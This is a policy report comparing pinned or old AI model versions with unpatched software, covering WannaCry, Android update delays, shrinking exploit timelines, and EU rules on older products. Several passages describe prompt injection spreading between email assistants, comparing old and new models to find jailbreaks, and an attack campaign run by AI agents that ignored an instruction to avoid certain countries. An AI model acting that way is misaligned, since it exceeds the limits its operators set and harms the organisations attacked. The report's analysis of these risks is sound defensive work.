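Researchers know little about what happens to people who stay on old AI models, but they have studied out-of-date software for decades. Usually a software maker learns of a security flaw and publishes a patch, some users install it, and attackers target those who haven't. The harm depends on how long users go without the patch.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited. The World Economic Forum's *WannaCry caused panic, but didn't make much money. Why?* (2017) lists the carmaker Renault, the delivery company FedEx and Russia's interior ministry among the victims, and puts total ransom payments at under $100,000.

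The disruption did far more damage than the ransoms, including at England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. At least 139 people had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, though NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. On the evening of the attack, a researcher activated a "kill-switch" in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more devices.

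WannaCry mostly hit Windows 7, although early accounts blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Windows 7 accounted for 98.4% of the attacks detected by the antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, though that figure covers only Kaspersky's customers. The security ratings firm BitSight put Windows 7's share of infections at 67%, according to Ars Technica. Most of the infected NHS devices also ran Windows 7.

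Windows 7 users could have installed the March patch. Eight weeks before the attack, and again two weeks before it, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts to install it. NHS Digital had no power to make them comply, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts, and none had passed. After the attack, NHS England worked with the practices' technology suppliers over the weekend, and by Sunday evening 44% of practices had the necessary patches.

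WannaCry is weak evidence about release delays because British hospitals could get the patch as soon as American ones could. The damage came from not installing it. The closest parallel in AI is a business that keeps its software on an old model after a safer one becomes available.

Some trusts had less choice about updating. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, including medical devices such as MRI scanners that only the vendor could update. A business that buys a chatbot may likewise be unable to change the model it runs on.

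Windows XP computers mostly escaped infection because WannaCry didn't work reliably on them, though Microsoft still issued an emergency patch for XP immediately after the attack. Attacks also rarely carried over between generations of Google's Gemma models, so an old version can sometimes protect its users by accident.

### Android updates by country

Phones offer better evidence on how security updates differ between countries. Google publishes patches for Android every month. Phone makers then adapt and test them for their own models, and a mobile carrier sometimes has to approve the result. Samsung would need about 20,000 variations of each update to cover every combination of model, country and carrier.

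Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, collected about 367,000 official update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. The records run from 2014 to 2023 and cover 97 countries and 109 carriers. About 97% of the records are for Samsung devices, so the differences between countries mostly reflect how one company distributes its updates.

The table shows three of the five best-served countries and three of the five worst-served. It covers Samsung devices during the period when the company had promised monthly updates.

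| Country | Updates received | Delay after the patches' release |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 39 | 21 days |
| Uzbekistan | 38 | 18 days |
| India | 37.5 | 19.5 days |
| Honduras | 17 | 48 days |
| Ecuador | 16 | 51 days |
| Jamaica | 15 | 52 days |

Users in the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, got fewer than half as many updates and waited about a month longer for each one. But the rich countries of Sweden, Norway and Belgium were also among the worst served for devices on quarterly updates. In the United States, four versions of the Galaxy Z Fold3 had gone almost ten months without an update while still on Samsung's monthly list. By then they had 142 known vulnerabilities, six of them critical.

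Carriers made little difference to the delay. Security updates took 29 days on average to reach phones sold under a carrier's brand, compared with 26 for others. Google's Pixel phones got every monthly update without delay, which suggests that a company with few phone models to maintain can avoid long waits.

Acar and colleagues recorded when makers released updates, not when people installed them, and did not count attacks. The phones on sale also differ between countries, which may explain part of the gap. Like GovAI's count of late AI models, the study measures delays in days but not how many people were harmed.

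A month's delay is probably more dangerous for a phone's security patch than for a new AI model. Google publishes its list of flaws when it releases the patches, so attackers anywhere can study them while people in Jamaica wait seven weeks for the fix. AI companies don't usually publish ways to attack an old model when they release a new one.

Phones also keep working after the updates stop. Acar and colleagues estimate that two years after its last update, an average device has 382 known vulnerabilities, about 50 of them critical. Attackers could exploit roughly 27% of such vulnerabilities remotely. A downloaded AI model also keeps working after updates stop, but one that runs only on its maker's service does not.

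### Exploits in days, patches in months

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimates that the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could greatly lower this average.

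Installing a patch promptly stops attackers who arrive later, even when others exploited the flaw before the patch existed. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out in July 2025, and three more did afterwards.

Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

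Organisations are taking longer to patch vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's report on a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

The credit-rating agency Moody's found even longer delays, with a median of 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for others, according to Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Moody's and Verizon used different data, so the longer delays don't show that patching slowed between the two studies. Both studies suggest that a typical organisation takes weeks or months to patch flaws.

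AI doesn't explain most of this deterioration. CPO Magazine notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the AI advances of 2026, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

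*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes an attack on print-management software used by schools and offices. On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

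A school that took the median 43 days to patch would have been exposed for about 39 days after the first break-in. Earlier access to a frontier AI model would have helped only if the school had used it to find and install the patch sooner. For most organisations, installing patches weeks sooner would probably do more good than getting a new model 13 days earlier, the time most people waited for GPT-5.6.

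Security patches can help attackers find the flaws they fix. An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with the old ones. This used to take skilled people some time. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has found an AI system designed to do this.

AI may be able to find an exploit without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one from only a rough idea of the flaw. An attacker could have done the same well before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which becomes riskier if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

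### Windows 10 in Europe

Europeans sometimes get better terms for old software than people elsewhere. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, when many people were still using it, some on computers that couldn't run Windows 11. The company offered consumers another year of security updates for $30, for 1,000 points from its rewards scheme, or free if they backed up their settings to its cloud.

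Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, objected to the conditions. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to provide the updates free in the European Economic Area without requiring the backup, although users still had to sign in with a Microsoft account. British users didn't get the concession because Britain is outside the area.

The concession probably protected some people who would otherwise have gone without patches to avoid the fee or the backup, but the number is unknown. It also shows that pressure on a company can make it safer to stay on an old version. Windows 10 users could get security fixes without accepting the new features of Windows 11.

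An AI company can't make quite the same offer, because retraining an old model produces a new version. The nearest equivalent would be a promise to keep updating the classifiers around a model until its retirement date. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement rules don't include that promise.

### The case for waiting

Installing every patch at once also has risks, because a faulty patch can break a working system. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out when an administrator should stop waiting. The chance of being caught by a faulty patch falls with time, as other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in rises as more attackers learn of the flaw. The administrator should install the patch as soon as this condition holds:

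*chance that the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from a faulty patch + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in without it × cost of recovering from a break-in*

To estimate the first term, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Makers released patches for 112 of them, and in 20 of those cases, or about 18%, later revised or withdrew the patch. The faults in these patches became public after a median of 17.5 days. The rate of discovery slowed noticeably after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers recommend that administrators who can't estimate the risk of attack install patches at one of those two points.

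Suppose that recovering from a break-in costs five times as much as recovering from a faulty patch, and that installation costs nothing. On the first day, when 18% of patches are faulty, a firm should install the patch if its chance of a break-in is above about 3.6%. After 17.5 days, half of the faulty patches have been exposed. About 10% of the patches with no known fault are still faulty, so the threshold falls to about 2%. A firm whose risk of a break-in rises from 1% to 2% over those 17.5 days should wait until the end of them, while one whose risk starts at 5% should install the patch immediately.

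The inequality is still useful, but the recommended waits are out of date. In 2002, attacks peaked long after a patch came out. The attack on the print-management software came four days after disclosure, so a ten-day wait would have been too long. Waiting makes more sense for a computer that outsiders can't reach over the internet. The sample was also small, and a patch that was later revised hadn't necessarily damaged anyone's system.

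A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, is the best-known recent argument for caution. The company released it on 19 July 2024 for its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. A new detection rule tried to read a 21st value when the software supplied only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

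A two-hour delay would have spared nearly everyone. Some customers had stayed one or two versions behind as a precaution, but that setting applied only to the main software, not to detection rules, so they got the faulty file too. CrowdStrike now releases detection rule updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

Pinned AI models have a similar gap, because the company can still change the classifiers around them. A badly tuned classifier could start blocking legitimate requests in a hospital's software overnight, even if the hospital had tested its model version carefully. Releasing classifiers in stages would limit the damage, but some customers would wait longer for the new protection.

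Beattie and colleagues' reasoning also applies to new models, though waiting works less well for them than for patches. A short wait would have avoided most of the trouble with the flattering GPT-4o update, but subtler weaknesses take longer to find. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about two months, so a business that waits longer than that for outside tests may get results for a model that is no longer the newest.

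A release delay makes everyone in a country wait equally long, although the best waiting time differs between organisations. A delay may suit a firm whose old model works well and is rarely given hostile material, but a firm whose assistant reads strangers' e-mails could need the new version on the first day.

Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice to wait before installing patches would become much less effective if everyone followed it, because nobody would be left to discover the faulty ones. This is less of a problem for AI models, since researchers can test a new version without putting it into service.

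### How new models differ from patches

A patch usually fixes one or a few flaws and leaves most of the program unchanged, while a new model can differ from its predecessor in its answers, its refusals and the code it writes all at once. Customers who want the new model's greater resistance to prompt injection must also accept its new weaknesses. EU law will require makers of many digital products to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, but this is much harder to do inside a model's weights.

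Changing AI models is more like moving from Windows XP to Windows 7 than like installing an ordinary patch. Some NHS trusts kept XP because their applications depended on it, just as some businesses have kept GPT-4o because their plugins were written for it. In both cases, upgrading could improve security but stop something important from working.

Faults in a new model are also harder to notice. CrowdStrike's customers knew about the fault within minutes because their screens turned blue. A model that has become easier to manipulate still answers ordinary questions normally, so its owner may not discover the weakness until someone attacks the model.

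Users can protect both old software and old models with safeguards outside them. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out of NHS organisations whether or not they had installed the patch. Such safeguards matter more as the time between disclosure and attack shrinks. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec wants organisations to assume that attackers will exploit their software and to stop relying on patches alone.

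Each NHS trust had to manage its own firewalls, and many didn't. Anthropic, by contrast, put a new classifier around Fable 5 for all users of its own services on the same day, without users having to act. Protection added around a model can still fall short, as it did for Opus 4.8 in coding.

A company that hosts a model can also keep a repair secret until everyone has it. A software maker has to publish its patch so that users can install it, which lets attackers study the change while many computers are still vulnerable. Attackers can't see a hosted model's weights before or after a repair. Even with an open-weight model, comparing the two versions would show billions of changed numbers with no obvious link to a particular weakness.

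New models can still give attackers some clues about weaknesses in older versions. Anthropic's system cards list attack success rates for older versions, so attackers can see where those versions are weak, though not which words to use. If an old version is still available, attackers can also send the same requests to both models and see which ones only the old model answers. Retiring the old version prevents this comparison on the company's own service.

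Attacks on ordinary software are usually more reliable than prompt injections. The same WannaCry code could infect one unpatched Windows 7 computer after another, spreading automatically through Windows' file-sharing feature. A prompt injection works only some of the time. In Anthropic's coding tests, about 7% of attempts succeeded against the unprotected Opus 4.8. An AI attack could still spread, though. If a hijacked e-mail assistant forwarded the hostile message to 100 similar assistants and 7% of them obeyed it, seven more would start forwarding it.

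The parallel with late patches is closest for downloaded models, because each operator has to install the better version, just as each NHS trust had to install the patch in 2017. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise attacks on them where the maker can't see.

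## European rules that treat older versions differently

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can sometimes gain a legal advantage by leaving a product unchanged. The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Makers of products already on sale when a stage begins get extra time to comply, or don't have to comply until they change the product. GovAI traced most late releases in Europe to data protection law, so these exemptions have probably done little to delay new models, but they may do more to keep old models inside other companies' products.

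### What Article 111 exempts

The exemptions are in Article 111. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4o, from an AI system, which is a finished product with a model inside. Systems are "high-risk" if companies sell them for sensitive uses such as hiring or education, or if they form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The current rules, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 111*, are:

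| On the market before | What Article 111 requires |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025: general-purpose models | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| 2 December 2027: high-risk systems for sensitive uses | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2028: high-risk systems in regulated products | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| The same two dates: high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
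| 2 August 2027: AI in the EU's large border and police databases | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| 2 August 2026: systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Marking of AI-made content by 2 December 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI, changed several of these dates in July 2026. The 2024 wording, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, exempted only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The new regulation postponed that cut-off by 16 months for sensitive uses and by two years for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models and the 2030 deadline for public authorities unchanged.

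Under the regulation's exemption for high-risk systems, a company that lawfully sells a single copy before the cut-off can go on selling identical copies without new obligations or certification. The law firm Cuatrecasas interprets the rule the same way in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Unless public authorities are the intended users, the exemption has no end date, so a company could sell a 2027 design to a new customer in 2035.

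### Old training runs and new versions

For general-purpose models, the exemption also covers new versions that a company develops from an old training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the stage in which it acquires its general abilities, and anything the same company later develops from that run counts as the same model. A company could therefore take a model it released in spring 2025, train it further to resist jailbreaks, sell the result as a new snapshot in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

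That reading avoids penalising safety updates, but it also lets a company keep building on an old base model without meeting the new duties. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company is doing this, since companies seldom disclose which versions share a pre-training run. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The uncertainty already affects enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers of newer models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Their duties include publishing a summary of the training data. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for these summaries and judged that 20 were missing, not counting models with the 2027 deadline. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published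 one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two are variants of one model, a single summary may be enough.

Most of the exempt versions, including GPT-4o, will probably be retired before their deadline, but people can go on running downloaded models after 2027.

### A hospital supplier's choice

The exemption for high-risk systems gives companies a stronger reason to keep an older model. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that sorts referral letters by urgency. The program is a medical device that needs outside certification, so its cut-off is 2 August 2028. The company launches it in 2027 with a pinned version of a language model. In 2028, a new version of the model comes out that is much better at ignoring instructions hidden in a letter.

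In an example with invented figures, testing and installing the new version costs €50,000 and full compliance with the AI Act costs €400,000. The better model would save €100,000 a year in claims and repairs for the company, which expects to sell the program for three more years.

| When the company switches | Cost | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2028 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €250,000 gain |
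| September 2028 | €450,000 | €300,000 | €150,000 loss |

A company that switches in July keeps its exemption because the improved design is on sale before the cut-off, but one that waits until September would do better to keep the weaker model. If its customers are public hospitals that count as public authorities, it will have to comply by August 2030 anyway. Switching in September then only means spending the €400,000 two years earlier, so the company has much less reason to wait.

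An older system that gets a new model keeps its exemption only if the new model is not a "significant" change of design. The AI Act's introduction equates this with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the maker did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to an exempt system, which never had an assessment under the Act. But a different model can change a system's accuracy and its resistance to attack, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat the replacement as significant. Adding a classifier in front of the old model is more likely to count as minor. The exemption therefore favours adding safeguards over replacing the model, even for tasks where safeguards can't make up for the model's age.

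The company may not be able to keep the same model for long, because model makers now retire many versions after little more than a year. A forced replacement after August 2028 could end the exemption. The company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where the model's maker can't retire it. But the maker can't repair it there either, so the rule gives the company a reason to choose the kind of model that is hardest to keep secure.

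### The freeze on medical devices

EU medical device law already treats older versions differently. The Medical Device Regulation replaced older directives in May 2021, but makers of devices approved under those directives may keep selling them for a transition period if they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. The period was due to end in May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended it to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, partly because certification bodies could not keep up and hospitals risked losing devices they needed.

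The extension matters for software because makers could certify many programs themselves under the old rules but need an outside body to do it under the new ones. Such a program can stay on sale with its May 2021 design for more than seven and a half years. Its maker can apply for a new certificate at any time and change the design once it has one, but this often takes more than a year.

Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities, allows some repairs during the freeze. It generally classes a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as a significant change, but not security updates or corrections of minor errors. A maker can therefore fix a security flaw in a login page without losing its transition rights. Makers can also carry out a corrective action that a national authority has reviewed and accepted. Replacing a language model to stop prompt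 injection is harder to classify, because it fixes a security flaw by changing the algorithm.

These rules show that lawmakers create such freezes and then prolong them, but not how many makers held back a safer design or whether any patient was harmed as a result.

American law offers a way to avoid part of the problem. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain software that reads X-rays on new scans every year, as long as its accuracy stays above an agreed level.

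Such plans work better for retraining a model than for switching to another company's. In 2027 the hospital supplier could not describe a language model that nobody had released yet. It could propose tests that any replacement must pass, but the FDA might find that plan too vague.

The AI Act has a narrower version of the same idea. When a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that its maker planned at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This helps companies that have already been assessed, whereas the exempt hospital supplier is trying to avoid assessment.

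### Duties that continue after release

The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, throughout a model's life, which discourages them from leaving old versions alone. Companies can show that they meet this requirement by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

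Signatories have to keep safeguards strong enough to withstand jailbreaks for as long as the model is in service. If the model's risks stop being acceptable, perhaps because attacks have improved, they have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. They also have to report a death within ten days of learning that their model may have contributed to it, however old the version. The requirement to maintain safeguards is the nearest European equivalent to a promise of updated safeguards, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirement rules lack. But it covers only systemic risks, which would not normally include the hijacking of one user's mailbox.

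The code also focuses outside scrutiny on the newest models. Signatories give independent researchers free access to the most capable versions on sale, and they have to send the EU's AI Office a new report every six months only for their most capable models. An older version can therefore lose much of this scrutiny, even though its maker still has to keep it safe.

Signatories can also do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks they have already found acceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it gives the other two similar safeguards, it does not have to start again for each one. Samwald and colleagues exempt such models from the researchers' access, the six-monthly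 reports and the published summary. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, signatories can also skip independent evaluation for these models.

This makes it easier to replace an old version with a safer one of similar ability, whereas Article 111 creates an incentive to keep the old one. A much more capable flagship model would not qualify, so the provision does little to speed up the releases that attract the most attention.

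Signatories compare models separately for each systemic risk, so the comparison can also miss weaknesses that matter to users. GPT-5.6 Luna is less capable than Sol, but in Gray Swan's tests attackers hijacked it more than twice as often as Sol. A company could accurately call such a model similarly safe on biological weapons even though attackers could more easily turn it against the company's customers.

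The code may even slow some fixes, because a signatory whose further training materially changes a model's abilities or behaviour must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the result. Adding a stricter classifier would rarely require one, so here too the rules make it easier to add safeguards around a model than to improve the model itself through training.

A newer ban applies to old and new systems alike, because Article 111 gives no exemption from the AI Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Their makers have to respond to reported misuse, including new ways around the safeguards. The July regulation sets the current state of the art as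 the standard for those safeguards, so the company behind a 2024 image generator can't rely on the ones it had in 2024.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers ordinary security flaws in hardware and software. According to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm, most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they will have to supply these updates separately from new features.

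The Act covers some AI products and not others:

| Product | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Robot or laptop with a built-in model | Yes |
| Installed assistant app that relies on its maker's own servers | Yes, including the processing on those servers |
| Chatbot available only through a website, or a model sold only through an API | Probably not |
| Open-weight model that a company supplies commercially | Unclear |
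| Medical device | No, because medical device law applies instead |

Open-weight models are hard to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. The program that runs the model is clearly software. A regulator might treat the program and the weights as one product, but a company could argue that the weights alone fall outside the Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts older products. Its main requirements apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the product's purpose does not count as a substantial modification, so makers can fix security flaws in an old product without losing the exemption. The hospital supplier would benefit from an equally clear rule in the AI Act. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had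 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, including those in older products.

A company that runs its own model could meet much of this in practice. Prompt injection that lets an attacker steal files fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability, but a model's tendency to flatter users does not. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was close to being a security update without new features. If retraining were the only way to remove a flaw, a company could argue that separating the repair from other changes isn't technically feasible.

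The five-year support period applies to the product, not to each model inside it, so it is compatible with models that last 13 to 29 months. The Act also lets software makers fix only the latest version if users of earlier versions can upgrade for free and without extra costs for adapting their systems. An assistant app that updates itself would usually qualify for this exception.

This arrangement suits downloaded models poorly, because a business that has retrained its copy of Llama would have to pay to retrain again when it moved to a newer version. If the Act applied to the weights, Meta might have to offer a fix for the old version as well. It could do this by updating its Llama Guard classifier, though Meta's licence would probably limit EU companies to the text-only versions.
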